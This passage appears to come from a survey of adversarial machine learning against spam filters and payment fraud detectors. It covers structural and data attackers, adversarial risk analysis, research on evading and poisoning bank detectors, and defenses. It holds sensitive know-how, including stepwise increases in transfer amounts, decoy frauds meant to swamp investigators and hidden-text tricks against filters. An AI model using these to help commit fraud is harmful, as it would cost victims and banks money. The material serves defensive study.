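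## From 2019: attackers who change the problem itself

A spammer who sends more of the same mail does not alter any existing email, so the formula in *Wild Patterns* describes this attack badly. In 2019, a group of statisticians began to treat such attackers separately. *Hypothesis Testing in Presence of Adversaries* (González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2021) studies a defender who must decide from observations which of several hypotheses is true, such as whether a batch of messages contains spam. The attacker can mislead the defender by perturbing the data the defender receives or by changing the parameters of the process that generates the data.

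In 2020, Rios Insua and colleagues included a similar distinction in a general classification of what attackers can do. A "data-fiddler" alters or crafts data through poisoning or evasion. A "structural attacker" changes the structure of the problem by affecting the parameters of the process. A "parallel attacker" makes decisions alongside the defender, and each side's losses depend on both sides' decisions.

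One attacker can do all of these things. In their example, an attacker adds spam, which changes its proportion (structural), alters some spam messages (data-fiddling), and also makes business decisions (parallel). Suppose a company that sells fake pills triples its mailings, adds words typical of legitimate mail to some of them, and halves its prices. More recipients now buy the pills, so each missed spam message does more harm. The 2014 model of Biggio and colleagues left out this change in harm.

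### A flood without a disguise

Suppose a filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail. If it receives 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spams, it delivers 990 legitimate emails and 50 spams, so 4.8% of the inbox is spam. If the spammer then sends 9,000 spams instead of 1,000, with the same mix of wording, the filter still catches 95% of them, but 450 get through and spam makes up 31% of the inbox.

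A defender who tracks only the filter's two error rates would notice nothing, because neither has changed. But the recipient has more spam to read, and anyone looking for a lost email in the spam folder has to search 8,560 messages instead of 960.

The defender can respond by estimating the class prior again. The share of spam has risen from 50% to 90%, which lowers the best threshold for the likelihood ratio to a ninth of its previous value. The filter then blocks more legitimate mail, and how much more depends on how far the two classes overlap. In one example, where the filter's scores for spam and for legitimate mail follow bell curves of equal width, the lower threshold catches 98.6% of spam but blocks 3.8% of legitimate mail.

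| | Before the flood | Flood, old threshold | Flood, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam received | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Spam delivered | 50 | 450 | 126 |
| Legitimate mail blocked, out of 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 38 |
| Spam share of the inbox | 4.8% | 31% | 12% |
| Total cost, in missed spams | 89 | 489 | 273 |

The last row is a weighted total of errors in which each false positive counts as 3.9 missed spams, the ratio at which the original threshold was best before the flood. Lowering the threshold is the right decision because it cuts this total from 489 to 273. But that is still three times the total before the flood, and 28 more people have lost a legitimate email that the attacker never touched.

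The flood therefore doesn't fit neatly under integrity or availability, since more spam gets through if the defender keeps the old threshold, and the filter blocks more legitimate mail if the defender lowers it. The attacker can also do some damage by ending the flood. Until the filter re-estimates the prior, it keeps blocking 38 legitimate emails in every thousand, at a cost of about 161 instead of 89.

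### Forecasting an attacker whose aims are unknown

To prepare for an attack, a defender needs some idea of what the attacker will do. Dalvi and colleagues predicted the attacker's behavior by assuming that each side knows the other's costs. Game theorists call such assumptions common knowledge, and *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) rejects them for security problems because adversaries try to hide information.

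John Harsanyi's partial answer, from game theory, gives each player a private "type" that determines what they want and believe. The opponent knows only how probable each type is. But both players must still agree on those probabilities, and Rios Insua and colleagues consider even this unrealistic.

Adversarial risk analysis drops the shared probabilities and works from one side's point of view, usually the defender's. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe how the analyst puts probabilities on the opponent's aims, capabilities, beliefs and kind of strategic reasoning, then solves the opponent's problem to forecast what they will do.

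For example, a spammer with one advertisement can send it as it is or add the word "meeting" at a cost of 1. The defender thinks that delivery is worth either 2 or 6 to the spammer, and that the spammer expects the word to raise the chance of delivery by either 0.2 or 0.6. The defender considers all four combinations equally likely and works out the spammer's best choice in each.

| Value of delivery | Expected rise in the chance of delivery | Expected gain | Best choice |
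|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .2 | 0.4 | Send unchanged |
| 2 | .6 | 1.2 | Add "meeting" |
| 6 | .2 | 1.2 | Add "meeting" |
| 6 | .6 | 3.6 | Add "meeting" |

The forecast is a 75% chance that the spammer adds the word. In a realistic problem, the defender draws thousands of random values for the attacker's aims and beliefs, finds the best attack for each draw, and counts how often each attack comes out best. In symbols, the probability of attack a is

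p(a) = P(a = the attack that maximizes Ψ)

where Ψ is the attacker's expected utility. Ψ is random because the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants or believes.

The defender then chooses the reply with the best average result over all the forecast attacks. For a spam filter, this means changing one line of Dalvi's calculation. Dalvi's filter added up the probabilities of every spam that the spammer would turn into the email x′. The new filter weights each original x by the probability that the spammer makes that change:

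P′(x′ | spam) = Σ p(x → x′) P(x | spam)

Suppose the plain advertisement makes up 8% of spam, and the same text with "meeting" added makes up 0.1% of undisguised spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail. An ordinary filter gives the version with "meeting" a likelihood ratio of .001/.005 = 0.2 and delivers it. The forecast raises the ratio to (.001 + .75 × .08)/.005 = 12.2, so a filter with a threshold of 9 flags it.

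The weights also fix a weakness in Dalvi's filter, which assigned zero probability to an undisguised spam message if disguising it was worthwhile. Here, a quarter of these spammers send the advertisement unchanged, so it still makes up 2% of spam. If the same text makes up 0.1% of legitimate mail, its ratio is 20, and the filter flags it too.

A forecast based on a range of possible aims is also less sensitive to small errors than one based on a single best guess. In the example, the average value of delivery is 4 and the average expected rise is .4, so the expected gain is 1.6. A defender using only these averages would predict that the spammer always adds the word at a cost of 1.5 and never adds it at a cost of 1.7. A defender using all four combinations would forecast a 25% chance that the spammer adds the word at either cost. Rios Insua and colleagues cite work that found this kind of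 instability in game-theoretic solutions based on single estimates.

The defender can improve the forecast as attacks arrive. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a defender who keeps several models of the opponent and a count for each. After each observed action, the defender adds one to the count of the model that fits it best. Suppose two models start with a count of 1 each, and six of the next eight attacks fit the first model while two fit the second. The counts become 7 and 3, so the models' weights are 7/10 and 3/10.

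### How well the forecast worked on spam

Naveiro and colleagues had already applied this method to classification under the name ACRA. Rios Insua and colleagues tested it on the data set from their one-word attack. The table's false positive rates for naive Bayes differ from the printed ones, for a reason explained below.

| Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
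| Naive Bayes, no attack | .886 | .068 | .190 |
| Naive Bayes, under attack | .761 | .068 | .500 |
| ACRA | .919 | .019 | .177 |

The paper prints .680 where the table has .068, but that figure can't be right. The data set, Spambase, contains 4,601 emails, of which 1,813, or 39.4%, are spam. If naive Bayes had blocked 68% of legitimate mail and missed 19% of spam, its accuracy would have been

1 − (.606 × .68 + .394 × .19) = .51

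Replacing .68 with .068 gives .884, close to the reported .886. The same correction gives .762 under attack, and the reported figure is .761. ACRA's figures are consistent as printed.

ACRA did better than naive Bayes did without an attack. Rios Insua and colleagues mention an explanation from work on adversarial examples, that preparing for an adversary acts as regularization and makes the classifier more accurate in general. Almost all of the improvement came from blocking less legitimate mail, although the attacker had altered only spam. This is possibly because ACRA expects many spam messages to contain an added good word, so messages without one look less like spam.

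The attack in this test was weak. A spammer who can add at most one of 54 words has at most 55 options, including doing nothing. If the spammer could change any combination of the words, there would be 2⁵⁴ options, or about 18 quadrillion, and the defender could not check them all. ACRA also requires the probability of each email within each class, which naive Bayes supplies but many other classifiers don't.

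The test also covered only evasion. Rios Insua and colleagues named structural attackers but did not test a defense against one who changes the proportion of spam. The method could cover this case, since a defender can forecast how much spam an attacker will send in the same way as they forecast how the attacker will disguise it.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

González-Ortega and colleagues applied the method to a problem in which the number of items matters. A defender receives a batch of items, some of which may be faulty, and must accept or reject the whole batch. The Spanish mathematics institute ICMAT (2021), in a summary of the paper, gives as examples containers at a port, packages of perishable goods and batches of electronic messages.

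Suppose a company receives messages in batches from another mail server and sees only how many there are. Each message is harmless with probability θ, independently of the others. One harmful message is as bad as several, because any of them could let an intruder in. Accepting a batch with a harmful message costs 1, and rejecting a completely harmless batch costs c. All m messages are harmless with probability θᵐ, so the company should accept the batch if

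1 − θᵐ ≤ c θᵐ, which is the same as θᵐ ≥ 1/(1 + c)

If θ is .99 and both mistakes are equally bad, the company should accept batches of up to 68 messages, because .99⁶⁸ is just over one half.

Now suppose batches normally contain either 40 or 50 messages, equally often, and an attacker sometimes adds ten harmful ones. Let r be the probability of an attack on any batch. If the company sees 40 messages, nobody has added any, and the chance that all are harmless is .99⁴⁰, or 67%. If it sees 60, somebody has certainly attacked. A batch of 50 could be an ordinary one or a batch of 40 with ten additions, so all its messages are harmless with probability

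(1 − r) × .99⁵⁰ = (1 − r) × .605

The company should accept a batch of 50 only if r is at most about 17%.

To estimate r, the company considers the attacker's decision. Suppose the attacker spends 7 to produce each harmful message and gains 10 if the company accepts it. Attacking is worthwhile if the attacker thinks the chance of acceptance is above 70%. If the company has no idea what the attacker believes, it might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Then r is 30%, the chance that a batch of 50 is harmless is 42%, and the company should reject the batch.

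But an attacker who foresees this decision won't pay to turn 40 messages into 50. If the company expects this, it should lower r and accept batches of 50 again, which makes the attack worthwhile once more. Rios Insua and colleagues deal with this regress by working through as many levels of "what they think I think" as the defender has information for. Where that information runs out, the defender uses a distribution that favors no answer, as the company did with the attacker's beliefs. If the attacker sees the defender's decision before acting, the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker expects it to be.

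An attacker who replaces messages instead of adding them leaves the batch size unchanged. With the same r of 30%, the chance that all the messages are harmless is .7 × 67% = 47% for a batch of 40 and 42% for a batch of 50, so the company should now reject both. Adding messages affected only its decision about the larger batches, because a batch of 40 could not contain any additions.

The researchers who introduced the term "structural attacker" have not applied it consistently to attacks like this. In 2020, they gave adding spam to change its proportion as an example of a structural attack. But *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Batch Acceptance Problems*, from the same group, calls an attacker who injects faulty items a data-fiddler. The disagreement seems to depend on what counts as one observation. Extra messages, such as a flood of email, leave the existing observations unchanged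 if the defender judges each message separately, but they alter the observation if the defender judges the whole batch or mailbox.

### Decisions made in parallel

Parallel attackers don't have to change the data or its source. Rios Insua and colleagues use a repeated two-player game of Chicken to illustrate the problem of predicting an opponent. Each player decides whether to give way or press on without knowing what the other will do.

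| | Other gives way | Other presses on |
|---|---|---|
| You give way | 0 for both | −2 for you, 1 for the other |
| You press on | 1 for you, −2 for the other | −4 for both |

The players could be two mail companies deciding whether to start a price war. If the other company gives way with probability p, a company earns p − 4(1 − p) on average by pressing on and −2(1 − p) by giving way. Pressing on is better only if p is above two-thirds, so the right decision depends on a forecast of what the other company will do.

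Rios Insua and colleagues had two reinforcement learning programs play the game. Such programs learn by trial and error which actions bring higher rewards. Two ordinary programs performed poorly because each treated the other as part of a fixed environment, while both were changing. When one program instead estimated its opponent's choices from how often the opponent had made each one, play settled into the best stable outcome for that program, in which it pressed on and the opponent gave way.

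In problems that involve a series of decisions, the players' actions also determine what situation comes next. Rios Insua and colleagues extended the usual mathematical model of such problems, the Markov decision process, so that the probability of each new state depends on both the defender's and the attacker's actions. The defender estimates the value of each choice by averaging over the attacker's forecast actions. The distinction between parallel and structural attackers is slight in this model, because an attacker's decision can change both the defender's losses and the process that produces the next case.

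### Can a defender tell altered data from an altered source?

In some cases, the defender cannot distinguish the two attacks described by González-Ortega and colleagues. Suppose payments arrive at a shop at random, one an hour on average, and a fraud detector looks at the gaps between them. One attacker tampers with the clock so that it records only half of each gap. Another makes payments arrive twice as often. In the standard model of random arrivals, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, and halving every gap changes that distribution in the same way as doubling the rate. No test on the recorded gaps can therefore show which attack occurred, however many gaps there are. Securing the clock would stop only the first attack.

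The difference shows in other data. Suppose the detector counts payments, which normally arrive at ten an hour. If an attacker doubles every recorded count, all the counts are even, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. If payments really arrive twice as often, the counts can be odd, and the standard deviation is only about 4.5.

Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, studied attackers who can choose only the probability distribution that the data come from. The defender sees n observations drawn at random from that distribution, then makes a single decision based on all of them. They contrast this with the more common line of research, in which the attacker picks the exact cases that the classifier will judge.

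In their game, an ordinary user's data follow a fixed distribution p. An attacker chooses a distribution q from a given set, incurs a penalty that depends on q, and wants the defender to mistake the resulting data for an ordinary user's. The defender wants to minimize a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms. Yasodharan and Loiseau proved that if both sides may choose at random, the game has an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. They also proved that the defender's errors at any equilibrium shrink exponentially as n grows, at the same rate as if the attacker always used q*, the distribution with the lowest penalty. With enough data, the defender will detect any permitted q, so accepting a higher penalty for a better disguise gains the attacker very little.

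For example, suppose ordinary accounts put a link in 20% of their messages. A spammer can choose any share between 60% and 90%, and 80% takes the least effort. The chance of an error after n messages then falls roughly in proportion to 0.8ⁿ, which is about 11% for ten messages and 0.001% for fifty.

An attacker who edits the observations may do much better. If the spammer can remove links from up to 60% of its messages after they are randomly generated, a spam account can look exactly like an ordinary one, and no amount of data will help tell them apart. *Detection Games under Fully Active Adversaries* considers an attacker who can distort the data under both hypotheses, to cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. If this attacker can also add links to ordinary users' messages, changing 30% of the messages on each side is enough to make the accounts indistinguishable, because both kinds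 then have links in half their messages.

The outcome depends mostly on the limits in each model, so these results don't show that changing the source is a weaker attack than changing the data. Yasodharan and Loiseau assume that the attacker can't choose p itself, and their result on error rates also requires the permitted distributions to be sufficiently far from p. If the spammer could put links in exactly 20% of messages, the defender couldn't detect the account from its links.

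Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant proved a more general result in *Adaptive and Oblivious Statistical Adversaries Are Equivalent* (2024). They compared two attackers with the same limits: an adaptive one, who sees the sample before corrupting it, and an oblivious one, who has to corrupt the distribution before anyone draws the sample. If a defender can solve a statistical task against the oblivious attacker, a defender with polynomially more data can solve it against the adaptive one. The defender collects a large sample and runs the original algorithm on a small, randomly chosen part of it. An attacker who sees 10,000 emails but doesn't know which 100 the filter will learn from gains little from having seen them.

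This equivalence removes one possible reason for a separate category, since seeing the actual data gives the attacker no great advantage. But a flood still differs from poisoning. To raise the share of spam from 50% to 90%, the attacker in the earlier example added 8,000 emails to 2,000, so 80% of the total came from the attack. Under Kearns and Li's limit, learning is hopeless if an attacker controls that share of the examples and can give them any content and label. Against the flood, the defender only has to estimate one new number, π, because the wording of spam and of legitimate mail has not changed. A theory that measures an attack only by how many examples it adds would greatly overestimate the harm the flood does.

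### When the altered data are true

Another difference is whether the defender should trust the data. During a flood, 90% of the mail really is spam, and a filter that learns this makes better decisions while the flood lasts. In the attack on the shop's clock, the recorded gaps are false, and a detector that adapts to them gets worse.

Attacks on reinforcement learning blur this distinction. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues studied an attacker who tries to make a program adopt a particular policy by changing the rewards, or the probabilities of moving from one state to another, while the program is learning.

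Suppose a bank's program learns whether to ask card users for a confirmation code. Asking prevents fraud worth 2 per payment on average but loses sales worth 1 because some customers give up, so it is worthwhile. An attacker then delays the text messages that carry the codes. The loss from abandoned sales rises to 3, and the program correctly learns to stop asking. When the attacker ends the delays and starts using stolen cards, the bank no longer asks for a code.

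Every record in the bank's training data was accurate. The attack is structural because it changed how customers responded to a request for a code, and it is also poisoning in a broad sense because it taught the program a wrong rule that it would apply later. "Structural" describes what the attacker changes, while "poisoning" describes when the change does its damage. Treating structural attacks as a third type alongside poisoning and evasion hides this overlap, which also appeared in the case of the poisoned intrusion detector.

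In research on graphs, such as networks of accounts linked by payments, "structural" has another meaning. A structural attack there usually adds or removes links. In the scheme of Rios Insua and colleagues, someone who forges a link in a stored graph is a data-fiddler, because the link is part of the data.

Later work by the same researchers has put less emphasis on the category. The abstract of the 2023 journal version of the paper by Rios Insua and colleagues mentions adversaries who manipulate input data but not structural or parallel attackers. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes the field as mostly concerned with evasion and poisoning. Adversarial risk analysis has meanwhile spread to other problems. Ruggeri (2025), who worked on the batch problem, has proposed using it in official statistics to protect classifications and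 people's privacy.

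## Mail and payment fraud: attacks tested and attacks observed, 2017 to 2026

In a laboratory test, researchers know which payments are fraudulent and can count how many get past the detector. A bank or mail provider under real attack sees only the attacks that it catches or its customers report. Tests of payment fraud therefore give success rates and sums of money, while accounts of real attacks usually describe what the attacker did but not how well it worked.

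### What a card thief cannot set

A thief can choose only a few features of a payment, such as its amount and time. Many of the other features summarize the customer's history. Lunghi and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that evasion algorithms usually change these summaries directly, whereas a thief can only submit payments.

Suppose a cardholder spends €40 twice a week, and a thief wants to take €400 in one day. A single payment of €400 would be ten times the cardholder's average, while ten payments of €40 would be normal in size but unusually many for one day. An evasion algorithm might find that the detector would accept a daily total of €400 with an average payment of €40 and only one payment that day, but no set of payments can produce all three values.

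The thief also has to learn quickly, because the bank may retrain its detector while an investigator is still deciding whether to block a card, and what the thief learned from earlier payments may no longer hold. Lunghi and colleagues noted that a thief with unlimited cards could use each card once and avoid waiting for the investigators. They did not determine how many cards a real attacker would need.

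### Testing frauds on a copy of the detector

An attacker can save cards by practicing on a copy of the detector. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute detector, which they called an oracle. Two years earlier, in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that disguises frauds to avoid detection and tested it on data from one of the largest Italian banks.

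The researchers used about 470,000 real online bank transfers from 2014 and 2015. These contained no known frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones, designed with the help of banking experts, to train the detectors. The hypothetical attacker has infected the victims' devices with malware, can read a month of their past transfers and can send money in their name. The attacker trains their own fraud detector, the oracle, on older data from the same bank, tests transfers with different times on it, and sends only those it accepts. The bank's staff can inspect about 1% of transfers, so the detector under attack flags the riskiest 1%.

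The table shows the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the bank's detector. An attack counts as detected if the bank flags any of the frauds against that victim.

| Transfers per victim | Victims | Attacker's target | Stolen, random forest | Attacks detected | Stolen, logistic regression | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of €2,500 | 80 | €4 million | €0.7 million | 93% | €2.3 million | 0% |
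| 10 of €10,000 | 160 | €16 million | €2.7 million | 84% | €7.9 million | 1% |
| 5 of €15,000 | 320 | €24 million | €8.1 million | 68% | €16.2 million | 5% |

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was much harder to fool than logistic regression. It still missed about 60% of the fraudulent transfers, but it detected most attacks because one flagged transfer is enough to expose the thief. If each transfer independently had a 62% chance of passing, five in a row would pass only 9% of the time.

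The paper recommends the last plan to the attacker because it stole the most money. Multiplying out the numbers of victims and transfers gives the three plans the very different targets in the table, although the paper describes their total target as the same. The attacker stole 16%, 17% and 34% of these targets from the bank with the random forest, so the last plan is still the best, but by a factor of two rather than twelve.

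Knowing only the detector's features, or only its training data, gave the attacker no consistent advantage. An attacker who knew everything could use an exact copy of the detector as the oracle and was never detected. Against the random forest, this attacker stole slightly less under the last plan, €7.7 million, because the exact copy rejected more of the proposed transfers.

One of the six detectors, Banksealer, was in use at the bank that supplied the data. Between 75% and 95% of the frauds got past it when the attacker knew nothing about it. This may be partly because the researchers kept the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, which treated mainly foreign transfers as suspicious. Carminati and colleagues also warned that real attackers would struggle to get a bank's data to train an oracle. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that frauds designed to fool one model of card payments can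 also fool others, so attackers may not need a close copy of the detector.

### Learning from accepted and rejected payments

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents a reinforcement learning attack that needs neither an oracle nor the victim's history. The program takes as input any features of the stolen card that the thief knows, chooses values for the features the thief controls, and submits the payment. It scores 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not, then adjusts its next choice.

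The researchers tested it on artificial payments and on a public set of about 250,000 real card payments made in Europe in September 2013. They paired each trained detector with a simple rule that rejected extreme values. The table gives the cumulative share of frauds that succeeded.

| Data and detector | What the thief controls | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
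| Artificial, random forest | Every feature | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Artificial, random forest | Not the card's or terminal's history | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Artificial, neural network | Not the card's or terminal's history | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real, random forest | A quarter of the features | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real, neural network | A quarter of the features | 88% | 94% | 96% |

The attack hardly worked in the second row, which is the most realistic of the artificial tests. The random forest missed 18% of frauds in the same data without any attack, so 4,000 attempts raised the thief's success rate by about ten percentage points. The neural network was about as accurate on ordinary frauds but missed almost all of them under attack. As with Lowd and Meek's two spam filters, accuracy in an ordinary test did not predict which detector was easier to fool.

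The thief could lose cards even where the attack succeeds, because the paper's model allows the bank to block a card after a failed fraud. In the first row, 1,000 of the 4,000 frauds failed. The model also lets the thief learn the result of each payment at once, without the delay that Lunghi and colleagues had described two years earlier. Half the payments in each data set were frauds, far more than in real payment data, and the paper doesn't estimate how much money the thief would make.

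### Frauds that could not exist

A test can also make a detector look safe because the attack produces impossible records. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, studied this problem with data on loans and payments. In the loan data, the monthly installment must follow from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

installment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1]

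A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an installment of $332. If an attack changes the amount to $9,000 but leaves the installment at $332, a simple check will reject the application before it reaches the model.

Zeng and colleagues first ran an attack that ignored the rules that make a loan record valid, then discarded the invalid results. On average, only 3.7 of the altered records were valid and changed the model's decision. They then made the attack recalculate the installment after every step and change only features that an applicant could influence, and the average rose to 2,832. Both tests used the same model, so the first count was low because the attack rarely produced valid records.

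The limits on the attacker had the opposite effect on a set of online payments. An attack that followed the data's rules produced 94 successful records on average when it could change any feature, but only 4 when it was limited to features a real attacker could change. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the features each model relies on. Loan applicants control much of the useful information, such as the loan amount and their stated income, while the payment model relied heavily on features that outsiders cannot change.

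This makes the attacker's capability more specific than "can change inputs at deployment". Two attackers who can both do that may have very different chances of success, depending on how much the features they control overlap with those the model uses.

### Frauds that become training data

A fraudulent transfer that evades a bank's detector can also poison it later, making further fraud easier. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues studied detectors that are retrained every week or two on recent bank transfers. The thief cannot choose the labels, but the bank treats any fraud it misses as a genuine transfer and trains the detector on it.

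The attacker starts with small transfers and increases the amounts as the detector adapts to them. The most cautious plan raises the amount by up to 75% each round, so a first transfer of €400 could be followed by transfers of €700, €1,225 and €2,144.

In each simulation, the attacker had thirty victims and two months. With little or no knowledge of the detector, the attacker stole between €42,000 and €388,000 on average, depending on the detector and the plan. The bank eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, but often only after the attacker had taken a lot of money. With full knowledge, the attacker stole up to €1.03 million and was never detected.

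It is hard to tell how much of this came from poisoning. The accepted frauds made up at most about 0.04% of all transfers, much less than the 1% in the Berkeley group's attacks on SpamBayes. The frauds also entered each victim's history, so after a few large transfers, the next one is closer to that customer's average and would look less suspicious even to a detector that never retrained. Paladini and colleagues found that retraining weekly or every two weeks mostly made little difference, but they did not test a detector that never retrained, which would have separated this effect from poisoning.

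If most of the damage came through the victims' own histories, where a few transfers can make up a large share of the records, these results don't contradict Lunghi and colleagues' view that payment systems are very hard to poison.

### What companies report about real fraudsters

Amazon uses a system called FraudFox to decide which orders to send to human investigators. In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) write that fraudsters "poke" around a system looking for holes, and that frauds can then gather just below the threshold for investigation. They illustrate this with a sketch rather than counts of real orders.

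That level depends on the price. Let v be the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price that the company loses in a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. The company should let an order pass if its estimated probability of fraud is below

(vm + c + f) / [v(m + d) + f]

The limit is 12.7% for a $500 order and 33% for a $50 order, assuming a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, an investigation cost of $5 and an annoyance cost of $10. A thief therefore has a reason to split one large order into small ones, unless the system also counts orders. To counter probing, FraudFox gives orders near the limit more weight when it retrains.

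*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes an incident in which attackers linked stolen cards to fake accounts on a platform, charged the cards to top up the accounts, and took the money out through fake sales by colluding merchants. The platform's staff responded with rules based on the number of top-ups, the share that failed and the amount of each payment.

Attempts fell in late November, but the new detection system went live only on December 19, 2025. The paper attributes the fall to the platform's decision to pause a promotion. Before-and-after comparisons can therefore mislead, since a drop in attacks may have nothing to do with the detector. The platform also changed the process that produces the cases by removing the offer that attracted the fraud.

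### False reports to Gmail

The clearest recorded case of attempted poisoning involves Gmail's spam filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

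Unlike the SpamBayes attackers, these attackers could control labels, a possibility Huang and colleagues had foreseen in 2011. Bursztein did not report how many false labels the groups submitted, what share of Gmail's training data those labels made up, or whether any spam got through as a result.

This case is hard to compare with laboratory tests because the attacker's share of the training data is unknown. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses the Spambase emails, among other data, and lets the attacker add points equal to between 5% and 20% of the number of clean ones. At 5%, an attacker would add 230 emails to a collection of 4,601, but 50,000 reports to a provider's training set of a million, which would require many accounts or a great many reports from each.

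Users can also attack other people's content with false complaints. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down in the app stores. Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization" and classifies it as poisoning, even though ratings can do harm without any model being retrained on them.

Bursztein also described a hidden-text trick from a few years earlier. A spammer noticed that when an email contained several attachment sections of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer put the names of many reputable websites in the first, where the filter would read them but the recipient would not see them. This is good-word insertion that leaves the visible advertisement unchanged. A filter could ignore hidden text or treat it as suspicious, but the rule would need to be designed with some care because ordinary newsletters also hide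 text, such as the preview line that appears in an inbox.

### Floods that hide something else

In some frauds, the attacker floods the victim's inbox to hide a genuine message. Before using a stolen account, a thief can sign the owner's email address up for hundreds of newsletters, so that the bank's warning arrives among the confirmation emails. A flood can also set up a scam in which someone phones the victim, claims to be from technical support and offers to fix the problem.

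These floods serve a separate crime, unlike the 2010 example of a mailbox full of replies. Each email may come from a real company and be harmless by itself, so a filter that judges emails one at a time is unlikely to block it. The flood can also corrupt the training data for the bank's detector, because a customer who misses the warning may never dispute the payment, leaving it wrongly labeled as legitimate.

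Card testing can flood a payment system in a similar way. A thief with a long list of bought card numbers tries small payments to find out which cards still work. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) notes that fraud attacks often begin with small amounts, which makes them hard to detect, though small purchases may have other explanations. A high share of failed payments in the top-up incident would also be consistent with card testing, but the paper describes the purpose as getting money out.

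Mailbox floods and card testing are structural attacks under the definition of Rios Insua and colleagues, at least when they change the mix of cases. People who work on fraud rarely describe them that way. Bursztein's three types of attack are adversarial inputs, data poisoning and model stealing, and a flood does not obviously fit any of them. The subtitle of *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* includes "structural information", but the phrase refers to evidence that the defender uses.

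### A review queue under a flood

A flood of payments can keep a fraud from being found even if the detector works as well as before. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 payments a day, of which 10 are frauds. Its detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. That gives 9 alerts on frauds and about 100 false alarms, or about 109 alerts. The bank's investigators can check 110 alerts a day, so they find all 9 of the flagged frauds.

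A thief then adds 1,000 decoy frauds, of which the detector flags 900. The investigators now have about 1,009 alerts and still have time to review only 110. If they choose at random, each alert has about an 11% chance of being reviewed.

| | Ordinary day | Day of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on the original 10 frauds | 9 | 9 |
| Alerts on decoys | 0 | 900 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts that investigators can check | 110 | 110 |
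| Original frauds they find | 9 | 1 |
| Decoys they find | 0 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are frauds | 8% | 90% |

Eight of the original frauds that investigators would normally have stopped have gone through, but the usual performance measures don't show this. The detector still catches 90% of frauds, and the share of its alerts that are correct has risen from 8% to 90%. The investigators find 99 frauds instead of 9, so they might reasonably think they are doing very well.

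Investigators usually start with the riskiest alerts instead of choosing at random. The decoys then help the thief only if they look riskier than the original frauds. If all 900 do, the investigators may find none of the original 9. A thief who knows this has a reason to make the decoys obvious, which is the opposite of evasion.

Each decoy also needs a card. A thief who is already testing cards could use those payments as decoys, and so would need fewer extra cards. The calculation shows that such an attack is possible, but not that thieves have planned one. If a bank finds real frauds hidden by a wave of small payments, the small payments may be a deliberate distraction, or two groups of thieves may have happened to be active on the same day.

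### Defenses against each kind of attack

Adversarial training, which trains a model on simulated attacks, has the best evidence of any defence against evasion. FraudBench measured how well a detector ranks frauds or bad loans above good ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The attack on the loan model lowered its score from .308 to .105. After adversarial training, the model scored .316 under the same attack. The improvement was smaller on two sets of payments, from .412 to .453 and from .501 to .577. Clipping unusual values did not help, and it made the results on payments worse.

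Paladini and colleagues used a similar defense against frauds that enter the training data. They took genuine transfers, kept the amount and time, and changed details such as the recipient and the internet connection, as a thief would have to. They labeled these artificial transfers as frauds and trained on the ones the detector had missed. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this usually cut the stolen amount by more than a third, and one type of detector stopped almost all the theft. With another type, the thief stole 32% more in one test than without the defense. Removing unusual training examples did not consistently help, because the thief had designed the transfers to look normal.

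The defense against evasion raised the number of false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. Without it, the detectors already flagged between 4% and 9% of genuine transfers. At a rate of 5%, a bank with 10,000 genuine payments a day would have 500 false alarms, and a 50% increase would add 250. The team in the previous example could not check even 500. A defense against evasion can therefore fill the review queue even when no attacker floods it.

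Google's defenses against false reports limit how much any attacker can influence training. Bursztein recommended capping the number of examples from each user, comparing each new filter with the old one on the same mail, and releasing the new filter only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of trusted examples.

To see what a cap on reports per account does, suppose a phrase occurs in 400 of 10,000 emails reported as spam and 10 of 10,000 reported as legitimate. The SpamBayes formula gives the phrase a spam score of .98. If fifty accounts each report 20 spam emails containing the phrase as "not spam", the score falls to .30. If the provider counts only five reports per account, the score falls to .61, which is still weak evidence of spam. An attacker with 200 accounts can still lower it to .30. Bursztein noted that such limits had helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet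 addresses.

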